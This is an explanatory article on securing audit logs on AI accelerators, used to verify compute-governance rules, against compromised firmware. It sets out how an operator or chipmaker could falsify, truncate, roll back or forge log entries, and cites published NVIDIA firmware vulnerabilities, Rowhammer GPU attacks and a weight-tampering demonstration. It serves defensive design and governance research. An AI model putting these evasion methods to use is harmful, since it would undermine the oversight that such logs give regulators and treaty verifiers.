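# Protecting audit logs on AI accelerators from compromised firmware

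## What an accelerator audit log records and who relies on it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for large-scale AI computation, such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) or one of Google's TPUs (tensor processing units), together with the board that carries it. An accelerator audit log is a record of the chip's activity that someone other than its operator can check later. Researchers have proposed using such logs to enforce rules on the training of large AI models. Training such a model occupies hundreds or thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, and a log on each chip would be evidence of what the whole cluster did. In most of these proposals, the chip's own firmware (the low-level code that starts and manages the device) writes the log, so whoever controls the firmware is well placed to falsify the log.

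Existing rules do not use such evidence. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the European, American and British approaches and found that all of them rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

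In the literature, the Prover is the party that operates the chips and must show compliance, and the Verifier is the party that checks it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023; Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022) describes two such relationships. In one, a government oversees companies on its own territory. In the other, governments check one another under a treaty, or an international body checks them. The Prover also relies on the log, because a country that has kept to an agreement needs more than its word to convince a suspicious rival. The parties mostly want to establish that no forbidden training run took place, so a missing entry can do as much damage as a false one.

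### The parts of an accelerator

The compute chip does the arithmetic, and the high-bandwidth memory beside it holds the data in current use. This memory loses its contents when the power goes off. During training, it holds some of the neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large network has too many weights for one accelerator, so the operator splits them into shards of millions or billions of values and places one on each accelerator. Every training step changes the shard, so a copy of it is a fairly exact trace of how far training has progressed and what went into it.

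The compute chip also contains smaller processors that run the firmware and manage the chip. In NVIDIA's GPUs, one of these is the GPU System Processor. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that it handles more than security, whereas the security experts they interviewed often favoured a region of the chip dedicated to security. The earliest firmware to run at start-up typically sits in a boot ROM, a read-only memory that is written at the factory and cannot be updated. Later stages usually sit in flash memory, which the vendor can rewrite to correct mistakes. Chips also have fuses, microscopic links that cannot be restored once blown. They suit values that must not revert, such as a cryptographic key or a minimum version number.

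The accelerator sits in an ordinary server. The server's main processor, the host CPU, loads programs onto the accelerator and handles disks and the network. The server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that can update firmware and control power even when the main system is off. The Prover's staff run both, so they have more than one way to access the firmware and complete control over the power.

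### Hashes, signatures and memory

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and finding different data with the same hash is infeasible. But computing a hash requires no secret, so a hash alone doesn't identify who made it.

A message authentication code is a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can recompute the tag to check whether the data has changed. They can also create valid tags, so if the Prover and the Verifier share the key and end up in a dispute, the tag doesn't show which of them made it.

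A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to produce one. A chip with its own private key can sign statements that the Verifier checks remotely. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend that the chip generate this key itself so that no copy exists elsewhere. They also warn that a cryptographic module's output can't be trusted if its input is corrupt, even if the module processes that input correctly. A chip given the hash of the wrong weights, for example, would still produce a valid signature.

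A log needs non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. Otherwise, the Prover could erase the record by switching the chip off. Flash and fuses are both non-volatile, but writing to flash is slow and wears it out, as O'Gara and colleagues note, and fuses are practical only for small values that rarely change.

### Shavit's logging proposal

Later work on accelerator logs often refers to the scheme Shavit set out in 2023. Its basic unit is the weight snapshot, a copy of the weight shard in one chip's memory at one moment.

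1. At every tick of the chip's clock there is a very small chance that the firmware raises an interrupt, a signal that briefly freezes the chip's work. The timing has to be random. A Prover who knew the schedule could swap in an innocent set of weights just beforehand.
2. The firmware copies the region of memory that holds the weights (call its contents ω) to the host CPU, which saves it in the Prover's own long-term storage.
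3. The firmware computes the hash h = H(ω), where H is a hash function that both parties have agreed on in public. It uses the chip's own processing power, which keeps the cost low.
4. It saves h for the Verifier to find.
5. Later the Verifier obtains h and asks the Prover for the snapshot behind it. Only ω will match, so the Prover cannot hand over something else.
6. The Prover also supplies a training transcript, meaning the training data, the settings of the run and intermediate copies of the weights. The parties check, without exposing the Prover's secrets, that this transcript would really have led to ω. From it the Verifier can work out the total computation, the kind of data used or whatever else the rule concerns.

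The log never contains the weights, which keeps the Prover's trade secrets out of it and makes it tiny. Shavit's worked examples use an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. At that rate, a year of entries with 32-byte hashes, a common length, would take up a little over a kilobyte per chip. The main overhead is the interruption to training, because the chips work in step and if one freezes, the others may have to wait.

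Some difficulties remain even without tampering. Programs keep their weights in different regions of memory, and the firmware has to know which region to copy. Shavit suggests logging the region that the Prover claims, along with the compiled program, so that the Verifier can test the claim afterwards. Accelerators also run climate models and other scientific work, and he knows of no straightforward way to tell these jobs from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the Prover allows the Verifier to monitor. Shavit also leaves secure and efficient protocols for checking the transcript to future work.

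He offers two options for the fourth step. The firmware can store h on the chip, in non-volatile memory "writable only by the firmware", which suits a data centre whose accelerators are cut off from outside networks. Alternatively, the chip can sign h with its private key, send it to a central server that the Verifier trusts, and resume work only once the server acknowledges receipt.

On-chip storage makes the firmware a single point of failure. The firmware chooses when to make an entry and which memory to read, computes the hash, writes the entry, and is the only code that can write to that storage afterwards. Restricting access to firmware protects the log well from the operator's programs and the host's drivers, but not from compromised firmware. There is also no dependable second record to compare the log with, because the Prover holds the full snapshots and would delete them too if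 it had something to hide.

The random timing adds a slight difficulty, because the Verifier cannot know exactly how many entries a chip should hold. At Shavit's average rate of one every ten days, a chip that has logged correctly for thirty days still has about a 5 per cent chance of holding none. An empty log on one chip is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Empty logs on hundreds of chips would be hard to attribute to chance, but the Verifier would have to examine many chips to find them.

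Sending the hash to a server only partly changes this. Once an entry has been sent, firmware compromised later cannot alter it. But if the firmware was compromised from the start, it can still hash the wrong region or send nothing.

Shavit recognizes how much depends on this code. He assumes hardware that accepts only signed firmware, blocks rollback to older versions, and supports attestation, a signed statement from the device about which firmware it loaded. For an accelerator without attestation, he suggests permanently pairing it with a host CPU that has it and letting the CPU direct the logging.

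### Three adversaries

Firmware is compromised if someone replaces it without authority or takes it over while it is running, or if the proper party builds it to misbehave and signs it. How much a defence helps depends on who is behind the compromise, and three cases need separate treatment.

An outside intruder gets in over a network or through a customer's account and never touches the machine. The intruder might want to hide the theft of computing time, or to corrupt the log so that the owner looks guilty. In this case the owner and the Verifier are on the same side. Ordinary computer security was designed largely for this situation.

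The chip's owner, the Prover, is a much harder opponent because it controls the host, the BMC, the power supply and the building, and has plenty of time. Shavit accepts the general view among hardware specialists that unlimited physical access can defeat both attestation and the enforcement of signed firmware, so he relies on inspectors to look for the resulting damage. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has historically served largely to protect users' privacy and confidentiality, whereas here the user may be the attacker. Features that work well for a cloud customer may never have been tested against an attacker who owns the chip.

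Finally, malicious firmware can come from the chipmaker, an insider able to sign firmware, or a thief with the signing key. It then has a valid signature and passes every check that relies only on signatures. Shavit mentions in a footnote that a chipmaker and a Prover might collude on firmware with a hidden way to disable logging, but he leaves the problem open. Baker and colleagues make such collusion central to their work, and consider cases where a government coordinates hardware designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users against the Verifier. They say most of the research problems this raises were getting little or no attention in early 2025.

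These adversaries can overlap, and they differ in how much they mind being caught. Shavit's Prover is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a scale that runs from attackers who spend little and are very averse to discovery, through those who spend heavily but still want to hide, to those who don't mind being found out. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) is a proposed secure processor that would monitor an accelerator and enforce agreed rules on it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) matches different defences to these attitudes. Tamper evidence, a trace that an inspector can find, may discourage a covert adversary. Against an open one, the report proposes an enclosure that can permanently disable the accelerator. An audit log is closer to tamper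 evidence, because it can expose an open violation but cannot stop it.

### Logging on accelerators in 2026

Accelerators already count memory errors, and servers' BMCs log overheating, power faults and failing parts. These health and error records are meant to help the operator decide what to repair, not to serve as evidence against the operator. A machine can keep them without keeping an audit log.

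Performance counters come closer, because a Verifier could learn something from them about how hard a chip had worked. Ansari lists the counters on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, which track arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic to other chips and to the host. However, the counters were designed for debugging, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can control and reset them directly. A Verifier also can't tell from a total which model the chip was training, as it could from a weight snapshot.

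No shipped accelerator appears to keep an audit log for an outside party. Ansari's April 2026 survey rates both on-chip metering and Shavit's scheme as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The ratings are based on published work, so a vendor's firmware could still contain an undisclosed logging function, though outside auditors could not use a log they did not know about.

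Several of the components are already on the market. The H100 has keys fused in by the manufacturer, a start-up process that verifies signed firmware, and attestation. Together these give a Verifier evidence that a particular chip loaded a particular version of firmware, but they don't show what the chip then computed. Baker and colleagues also mention a limited open-source tool for workload certificates, which are signed statements that a given model came from given code and data. Omission is again a problem, because a Prover could certify its permitted runs and leave out the rest. They think a permanently enforced secure boot, in which each stage of start-up checks the next stage's signature before running it, might close this gap by ensuring that the chip always runs software that issues the certificates.

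Even so, they treat on-chip logging as one of six layers of verification, alongside devices that tap network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, and several methods that depend on people. They include it because only the chip has direct access to the computation, which every other layer has to infer from outside. Their main objection is that the same chip then both runs the workload and attests to it, so improving security may delay or slow down a product whose buyers want speed. They think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, though existing ones might turn out to be good enough. Flaws in the silicon are usually permanent, and by their rough estimate, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

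O'Gara and colleagues, whose report grew out of an August 2024 workshop, focus more on the components. A trustworthy record would need meters that the user cannot reset and memory that only one designated part of the chip can read and write. They think the non-volatile storage in ordinary chip designs is nearly adequate for this memory, but it would need to be rewritten more often and secured more strictly. Much of this technology is already used for other purposes, and they want it tested against attackers with far stronger motives.

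Papers differ somewhat on where logging should happen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists methods to "accurately verify and log" an accelerator's operations among the research still to be done, and recommends finding out whether processors already inside accelerators could do the monitoring after a firmware update. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes many small security circuits spread across the chip, each able to block part of its work. As a possible extension, each circuit could sign a record of the computations it had allowed.

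The firmware update would be much quicker and could reach chips already in service, but firmware would still control the log. Separate circuits could write the log instead of the chip's ordinary firmware, but they would require new silicon. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms of this general kind, and another four years before enough chips have them.

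## What compromised firmware can do to a log

An auditor depends on four properties of a log. Integrity means each entry was accurate when written and nobody has changed it since. Completeness means no entry is missing. Freshness means the auditor has the latest version. Availability means the firmware can write to the log, and the auditor can read it, whenever they need to.

Compromised firmware can destroy any of these, but some attacks leave much more for an auditor to find than others. The table below assumes the simplest form of Shavit's proposal, a plain list of hashes in non-volatile memory that only the chip's firmware can write to.

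| Attack | Property lost | What an auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting entries | Integrity | A list of normal length, in which the changed entries look like all the others |
| Erasing entries | Completeness | A shorter list, with a gap if the entries have numbers |
| Cutting off the newest entries | Completeness | A list that stops early, with no gap in the numbers |
| Restoring an old copy | Freshness | A genuine log that is out of date |
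| Filling or wearing out the storage | Availability | Far too many entries, a fault, or nothing readable |
| Failing to record | Completeness | A chip that seems to have been idle or switched off |
| Recording false entries | Integrity | A well-formed log of work that the chip did not do |
| Showing different logs to different auditors | Integrity | Nothing unusual, unless the auditors compare their copies |

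### Attacks on stored entries

A hash looks like a random string, so an auditor can't spot a replaced one by reading the list. If the firmware overwrote the entry with random bytes, the Prover will have no matching weight snapshot when the Verifier asks for it, and can only claim that the storage failed. The Prover is safer if the firmware substitutes the hash of innocuous weights, which the Prover can then produce. But it also needs a training transcript that leads to those weights, so it must have carried out a permitted training run somewhere.

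Compromised firmware can erase log entries. If the firmware numbers its entries, removing one from the middle leaves a gap, although the same firmware could renumber the rest. Removing entries from the end is easier because the remaining numbers are already in order. An auditor can't detect this without separately knowing how long the log should be. The newest entries are also the ones an intruder most wants to remove, since they cover the period of the break-in.

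Restoring an old copy of the log can look the same as cutting off the end, but it defeats more defences. Suppose the chip stores a count of its entries, or a hash of the whole list, next to the log. Firmware that only shortens the list leaves a mismatch, but if it restores everything from last month's copy, the old count and hash match the old log. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare the log with something that was not rolled back, such as notes from the last visit or a monotonic counter (a stored number that can only increase).

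Firmware can also attack the log's storage without targeting any particular entry. It might write junk entries until the log is full or, if the log overwrites its oldest entries, until the real ones are gone. It might also rewrite the same flash cells until they fail. Junk entries would be easy to notice in Shavit's scheme, where a chip should gain only three or four entries a month. Worn-out flash is harder to attribute to an attack because memory also fails by itself, so the auditor would probably have to compare failure rates across many chips.

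### Attacks on the act of recording

Compromised firmware can leave stored entries alone and skip new ones. Random timing makes the missing entries harder to detect, but less so as the number of chips grows. Suppose chips make one entry every ten days on average, Shavit's figure, and compromised firmware skips half of them. After a hundred days, a chip will hold about five entries instead of about ten. Intact firmware would leave a chip with five or fewer about 7 per cent of the time, so one such chip is weak evidence of tampering. Across a thousand chips, the Verifier would expect about 10,000 entries, give or take a few hundred, and would find about 5,000. The Prover might reply that the chips were switched off half the time, and the log alone couldn't show whether that was true.

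False entries avoid this shortage. The firmware makes an entry whenever one is due, but hashes a region of memory that holds innocuous weights. The entry is false when written and nobody alters it afterwards, so it passes every test for later changes.

Compromised firmware can keep two versions of a log and show each inspector the one that fits what the Prover has told that inspector. Both versions may be complete and well formed. This attack matters most where several parties inspect separately, as rival governments might under a treaty. If the chip signs the logs it provides, two conflicting signed logs are strong evidence of misconduct, but the inspectors will find the conflict only if they exchange copies.

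### Before and after the compromise

What a log format can do about these attacks depends on when the compromise happened.

```
first entry                compromise                       audit
    |--------------------------|------------------------------|
      intact firmware writes     compromised firmware writes

      A suitable format can      No format can show whether
      expose later changes       these entries are true or
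      to these entries           whether any are missing
```

Entries from before the compromise were accurate when intact firmware wrote them, so they only need protection from later changes. Intact firmware can provide this, even though the compromised firmware will later control the storage, by destroying the secret needed to rewrite an old entry convincingly or by sending a copy of the entry elsewhere. Nobody can then change the entry without detection, a property cryptographers call forward integrity. An entry is protected only once the firmware has finished one of these steps, so an intruder may still be able to tamper with the last few entries.

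After the firmware is compromised, it can write the log that intact firmware would have written for a permitted model while the Prover trains a forbidden one. It has the same keys, clock and storage as the intact version, so the two logs can be identical. Any test the Verifier applies to the log that rejects the false one would therefore also reject the log of an honest Prover who had trained the permitted model. Numbering, signatures and hashes that link each entry to the previous one don't help the Verifier distinguish the two cases, because the compromised firmware produces all of them too.

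Asking for the snapshot and transcript makes this deception harder but doesn't prevent it. The Prover must have a permitted run to show, but it could carry one out on chips that the Verifier doesn't monitor. It could also have the firmware record very little and claim that the chip was mostly idle. However, the argument applies only to evidence that the compromised firmware controls. Data from a power meter, a network tap or another chip's log might contradict the false record.

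The Verifier rarely knows when a compromise began. If researchers discover in September that a flaw has been open since March, the Verifier has to doubt every entry since March, even if nobody used the flaw. If the chipmaker built the firmware to misbehave, the compromise was there from the start, and no trustworthy entries precede it. If a restart later loads intact firmware, new entries are reliable again, but those made during the compromise remain untrustworthy.

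Regular audits limit how much of the existing log compromised firmware can tamper with, because it can't alter entries that the Verifier has already collected. It can still write false new entries. To deal with those, designers have to prevent compromised firmware from running, make its presence visible so that the Verifier knows which entries to discount, or have a component that the firmware doesn't control record the log.

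### Published flaws in management firmware

Outsiders can't easily judge how hard it would be to compromise an accelerator's firmware, because vendors keep most of the code secret. There is better public evidence for the BMC, the small computer that manages a server. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* (June 2025) describes a study by the company's offensive security team of BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which is common in data-centre servers. The team worked from a copy of the firmware, without source code. It found 18 vulnerabilities, ranging from poor password handling to memory errors, and built nine working exploits.

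With control of the BMC, the team got into the host's operating system without a password. It could also read and write the flash memory that holds the host's start-up settings, which let it turn off secure boot. NVIDIA stresses that the team tested this rather than inferring it. One of the flaws, in code that handles telemetry for logging, let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in. The firmware also lacked several protections against memory attacks that have long been standard elsewhere. AMI received the details so that it could issue fixes, which only protect servers whose operators install them.

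The study did not go as far as changing an accelerator's firmware. An intruder who controls the BMC could cut the power to interrupt logging, or try to install something else on the accelerator. The Prover already administers the BMC, so it doesn't need exploits to control it. Protection against the Prover therefore depends mainly on what a BMC administrator can do to the accelerator.

In March 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in its HGX systems, which put eight GPUs on a board with its own management controller (HMC). According to NVIDIA's description, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025), someone with administrative access to the BMC of a Hopper system (the generation that includes the H100) could gain administrative access to the HMC. The stated consequences include running code, tampering with data and denial of service, and the severity score is 8.1 out of 10. NVIDIA does not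 mention logs or say whether the attacker could alter the GPUs' own firmware. Still, the flaw would let a Prover use the BMC, which it is supposed to control, to gain control of a computer on the accelerator board.

*CVE-2025-23337* (INCIBE, September 2025) lists the same kind of flaw, in almost the same words, in systems built on the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 chips.

The other Hopper flaw from March 2025 was in the vBIOS, firmware that a GPU uses when it starts. According to NVIDIA's description in OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025), a customer with access to the GPU could write to an unsupported register and put the chip in a bad state. The only stated impact is denial of service, and the flaw has a severity score of 6.8. NVIDIA released updates for both Hopper flaws, according to a UAE Cyber Security Council advisory.

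A denial-of-service attack could make a log unavailable, but a Prover would gain little from simply crashing its own accelerator, because training would stop too. A fault that disabled logging and left the rest of the chip working would be more useful to it. Repeated crashes might still give the Prover an excuse for missing entries. They would be more useful to an intruder who wanted to make the owner look guilty.

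Another vBIOS flaw involved debug access, which engineers use to examine and control a chip while looking for faults. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025) reproduces NVIDIA's warning that a misconfiguration could let an attacker set an unsafe level of this access on HGX and DGX systems (DGX is NVIDIA's line of complete servers). The flaw affected Hopper releases up to 1.7.1 and, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), Blackwell releases up to 1.2.0. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23302* (2025) lists a similar misconfiguration in a component called LS10. NVIDIA again gives denial of service as the possible result, and the vBIOS flaw has a severity score of only 4.2. Debug access to the processor that writes a log could be far more serious, because it might let someone read the signing key or change an entry before the firmware stores it. These records don't show that either misconfiguration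 allowed this.

The severity scores also suit a different adversary. The two Hopper flaws score lower because the attacker must already have high privileges. A lower score makes sense for a cloud company worried about outsiders, but it should not reassure a Verifier worried about the owner, who has administrative access from the first day.

### Changing what the firmware records

An attacker who can change the data that an accelerator's firmware reads may not need to compromise the firmware itself. Eclypsium, a security company, demonstrated something close to this on an NVIDIA computing platform in October 2026. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes it as a joint demonstration with NVIDIA of how compromised infrastructure could alter a model and its reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it.

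According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay home. The attack took less than a minute. The attacker generally needed network access to the BMC or a data processing unit (DPU), a separate processor that helps run the data centre, and certain security settings had to be off.

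An attacker who can change weights in memory could also make intact firmware hash false weights. Shavit's random timing is meant to make this difficult. Eclypsium's demonstration did not involve a log, so it did not test that defence.

An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that such controls depend on how operators configure and use them. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the danger, as its *AI Infrastructure* advertises a product that checks GPUs, servers and BMCs in AI data centres. But the two accounts are compatible, and both imply that a Verifier would need to know how the machine was configured, which the Prover normally decides.

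The DPU's part in the attack complicates the idea of having a separate device keep the log, which helps only if that device is harder to compromise than the firmware that would otherwise keep it. NVIDIA promotes its BlueField DPUs for this work and says that their monitoring continues even if the host is compromised, because the DPU is isolated from the system it protects. That claim doesn't cover an attacker who already has access to the DPU, and such access was one of Eclypsium's starting points.

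### Control of the host

Several attacks published in 2026 used Rowhammer to gain control of a server through its GPU. In Rowhammer, rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. These attacks are easy to mistake for attacks on accelerator firmware.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) started with an ordinary user's program on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a card widely used in workstations and also available from cloud providers. They flipped bits in the tables that determine which parts of the GPU's memory each program may use, which gave the program access to all of that memory, including other users' data. The program then corrupted data belonging to the GPU's driver on the host and gained full administrative control of the host. The attack worked even with the IOMMU enabled. This hardware restricts which parts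 of the host's memory a device can reach. Two related attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, required the IOMMU to be disabled, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

GPUBreach assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra data with the memory's contents, and on these cards it corrects one flipped bit in a small block and detects two. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then produced far more flips, between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four workstation cards with ECC off. With ECC on, they tested only the A6000, and caused a total of 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it wrongly treated as corrected. The triple flip was enough to take over the host with the IOMMU on. Some of the detected errors also allowed a takeover, because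 the card kept running for about ten milliseconds before it shut the program down, but only with the IOMMU off.

ECC still slowed the attack. On the A6000, the whole process took about a minute without ECC, but with it the researchers needed about four days to find usable errors and then less than two minutes for the attack itself. This may explain why OSG (2026), a computing consortium, still told operators to enable both ECC and the IOMMU after the GPUThor results.

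Neither result applies directly to the accelerators that companies use to train large models. Most of these use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Lin and colleagues produced no bit flips on the HBM cards they tested for GPUThor. That doesn't prove HBM cards are safe, and they suggest that later work might extend such attacks to newer GPUs.

Controlling the host is also different from controlling the accelerator's firmware. The GPUBreach paper does not list control of the GPU System Processor's firmware among its exploits. An intruder on the host could delete the full weight snapshots or stop hashes from leaving the machine. The intruder could also try to load altered firmware onto the accelerator, but the signature check should reject it unless the intruder has a stolen key or a way around the check. If the hardware does reserve the log's storage for the firmware, the intruder could not directly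 rewrite its entries.

Access to all of the GPU's memory is arguably the greater danger to a log, because a program with such access could alter the weights before the firmware hashed them, much as in Eclypsium's demonstration. These attacks matter most when the adversary is a cloud customer or an outside intruder. The Prover already controls the host, so Rowhammer adds little to what it can do.

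### Known tampering with accelerator records

None of the studies, advisories or vulnerability records described here reports anyone overwriting an accelerator audit log. That is weak evidence of how secure such a log would be, since no shipped accelerator appears to keep one for outside auditors. There is also little sign of real attacks on the surrounding firmware. The public records for CVE-2024-0141 and the debug-access flaws list no known exploitation, and heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* found no reports of ongoing attacks when NVIDIA fixed a batch of flaws in its DGX, HGX and networking products. However, a successful firmware attack might go unnoticed for a long time.

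People have altered other records on GPUs, and the clearest case comes from the GPUThor experiments. When the A6000 detects a memory error that it can't correct, it permanently replaces the damaged row of memory with a spare after the next reset. These replacements interfered with the experiments, so Lin and colleagues rewrote the InfoROM, a small store on the card, before resetting the card, and it did not replace the row. The InfoROM is not an audit log, and the researchers were working on their own workstation card. But they were in the Prover's position, and they changed stored information on the card without first compromising its firmware. An audit log would need storage that is much better protected from the owner.

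The same experiments revealed weaknesses in the card's error records that an attacker could exploit without rewriting them. The counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops increasing. An attacker could therefore hide later errors by causing thousands of others first, much like filling up a log. The researchers also made a working card appear defective. After the ninth uncorrectable error in one section of memory, which took less than 18 hours to reach, the card set a flag that qualified it for replacement by the manufacturer. The errors were real, but the firmware's record did not show that someone had caused them deliberately.

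Attackers can also interrupt monitoring remotely, without touching the firmware. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a flaw in DCGM Exporter, host software that reads temperatures, utilization, power use and errors from NVIDIA GPUs and publishes them for other monitoring systems. Researchers at Lava found more than 2,000 servers, with over 12,000 GPUs, exposing this service to the internet without a password. About a quarter also exposed debugging pages that an attacker could use to exhaust the service's memory and crash it, leaving the operator unable to monitor the GPUs. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.2 and published a bulletin in July 2026. The attack doesn't affect records already collected, but it leaves a gap that an operator could easily attribute to an ordinary software crash.

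## Secure boot and control over who signs firmware

Secure boot is the usual way to stop a chip from running altered firmware. Each stage of start-up checks the signature on the next, so a Prover without the signing key can't replace the logging firmware with a version that records nothing. The protection depends on the quality of the checking code, the secrecy of the key, and what the key holder is willing to sign.

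### From read-only code to the logging firmware

Designs differ in detail, but a typical sequence runs as follows.

1. When the power comes on, a processor on the chip runs the boot ROM. Nothing checks this code, which is acceptable only because it is read-only.
2. The boot ROM fetches the next stage from flash memory. The file, called an image, contains the code, a header with details such as the version number, a public key and a signature.
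3. The boot ROM hashes the public key and compares the result with a hash that the manufacturer burned into the chip's fuses. This stops an attacker from supplying a different key. Fuses hold the hash because it is much smaller than the key: a 4096-bit RSA key, a common type, takes up more than 500 bytes, and a hash can be as short as 32.
4. It hashes the header and the code, then uses the public key to check that the signature matches. The signature has to cover the header as well, or an attacker could change the version number.
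5. It compares the version number with the lowest version the chip accepts.
6. If every check succeeds, the boot ROM starts the new code, which checks the stage after it in the same way. The last link in the chain is the firmware that writes the log.

The boot ROM should copy the image into memory that nothing else can write to, then check that copy. Otherwise, someone could swap the contents of the flash after the check but before the code runs.

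If a check fails, the chip may stop, try a second stored copy or wait in recovery mode for a valid image. A chip with an audit log must also block all computing in the meantime. Otherwise, the Prover could damage the logging firmware on purpose and train a model without a log.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the H100's boot sequence from intercepted traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip, since most of the firmware is closed. A small processor, the Foundation Security Processor, goes through secure boot early in the sequence. NVIDIA's driver on the host then sends it the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip, and the security processor checks NVIDIA's signatures before starting that firmware. If NVIDIA added logging to this firmware, the Prover's server would deliver the logging code at start-up. The signature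 check would limit the Prover to genuine NVIDIA releases, but the Prover could still choose which release to load.

Older accelerators have fewer of these protections. NVIDIA has authenticated GPU firmware since the V100. It added firmware encryption, revocation and countermeasures against deliberately induced faults in the two generations before Hopper. Hopper was the first generation with a root of trust on the chip. A rule that covered a mixed fleet would therefore give the Verifier weaker assurance about the older chips.

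### Old firmware with a valid signature

Suppose version 7 of a chip's firmware is the first to keep an audit log. The chipmaker signed both version 6 and version 7, and both signatures remain valid. A Prover who reinstalls version 6 is running genuine, unaltered firmware that keeps no audit log.

Anti-rollback prevents this with a minimum version number, m, stored in fuses. The chip runs an image only if its version number is at least m. While m is 6, the owner can run version 6 or 7. Once m is 7, the chip rejects version 6, and the owner can't lower m because blown fuses can't be reset.

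Someone still has to raise m, and NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* describes how this works on one of its automotive chips. The minimum for NVIDIA's own firmware is the sum of two numbers. NVIDIA burns the first into fuses at the factory, and later software can't change it. The second can increase after the chip is sold. It is a count of blown fuses, so a field of 32 fuses allows 32 increases over the chip's life.

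After newer firmware has started, the chip's software can raise the second number only if the device maker has opted in and the voltage and temperature are suitable for blowing a fuse. Only software enforces the opt-in requirement. If the voltage or temperature is unsuitable, the chip carries on and tries again at the next start. If the chip stores two copies of its firmware, the new minimum is the lower of their two version numbers, so that it can still fall back on the older copy.

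These conditions make sense in a car, which has to start reliably. In a data centre, they would let the Prover keep the minimum at 6 by leaving version 6 in place as the second copy. The Prover also controls the power and cooling. A chip with an audit log would need to raise the minimum without the owner's cooperation.

It also matters which code compares the version numbers. On the automotive chip, the stage that loads an image usually checks its version, and the image may check its own version again after it starts. For firmware on the chip's small Falcon controllers, NVIDIA documents only the self-check and lists the loader's check as to be determined. A self-check can't block a release from before NVIDIA wrote the check, because that release doesn't contain it.

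An attacker could also abuse the mechanism by raising the minimum version above every existing one, which would leave the chip unable to start. To prevent this, NVIDIA's software can lock the fuses before it hands control to the operating system. An intruder who got in before the fuses were locked might still be able to disable a company's accelerators permanently.

Anti-rollback has no effect until the owner installs version 7 for the first time. Shavit points out that a Prover might wait until shortly before an inspection to install the update, and suggests that chips attest to it well in advance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses firmware that would need occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep working. The manufacturer or regulator could make authorization conditional on installing updates, but that would not help with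 chips whose current firmware does not require authorization.

### Rollback limits on NVIDIA's data-centre products

NVIDIA's data-centre documentation, written for administrators, doesn't always explain what enforces the limits it lists. The clearest example is in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. For customers who use Secure AI, a mode that protects their data from whoever runs the server, NVIDIA does not support downgrading HGX Hopper firmware from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. Hopper releases up to 1.7.1 also contain the debug-access flaw that NVIDIA disclosed in 2025. That may explain the cut-off, but NVIDIA gives no reason. "Not supported" could mean that the hardware rejects the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA won't help if something goes wrong.

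Another limit applies to retimers, chips that clean up the signals travelling between components. According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for the DGX B200, rolling back from firmware bundle 26.07.1 fails for the retimers, even though the earlier bundles contain the same version of their firmware. NVIDIA calls this a "design limitation" and does not connect it with security. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for the DGX H100 and H200 also lists a retimer limit.

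Owners can still reverse some updates. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a chapter on forcing a firmware downgrade, which helps administrators when new firmware causes crashes. A Verifier would need to know which components allow downgrades. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists seven kinds of component on the GPU tray that have their own firmware version, and more on the motherboard, including parts from Intel, Samsung, Broadcom and Astera Labs. Enforcing a strict minimum version on the processor that writes the log is of limited use if the owner can install vulnerable firmware on a neighbouring component that can tamper with the log.

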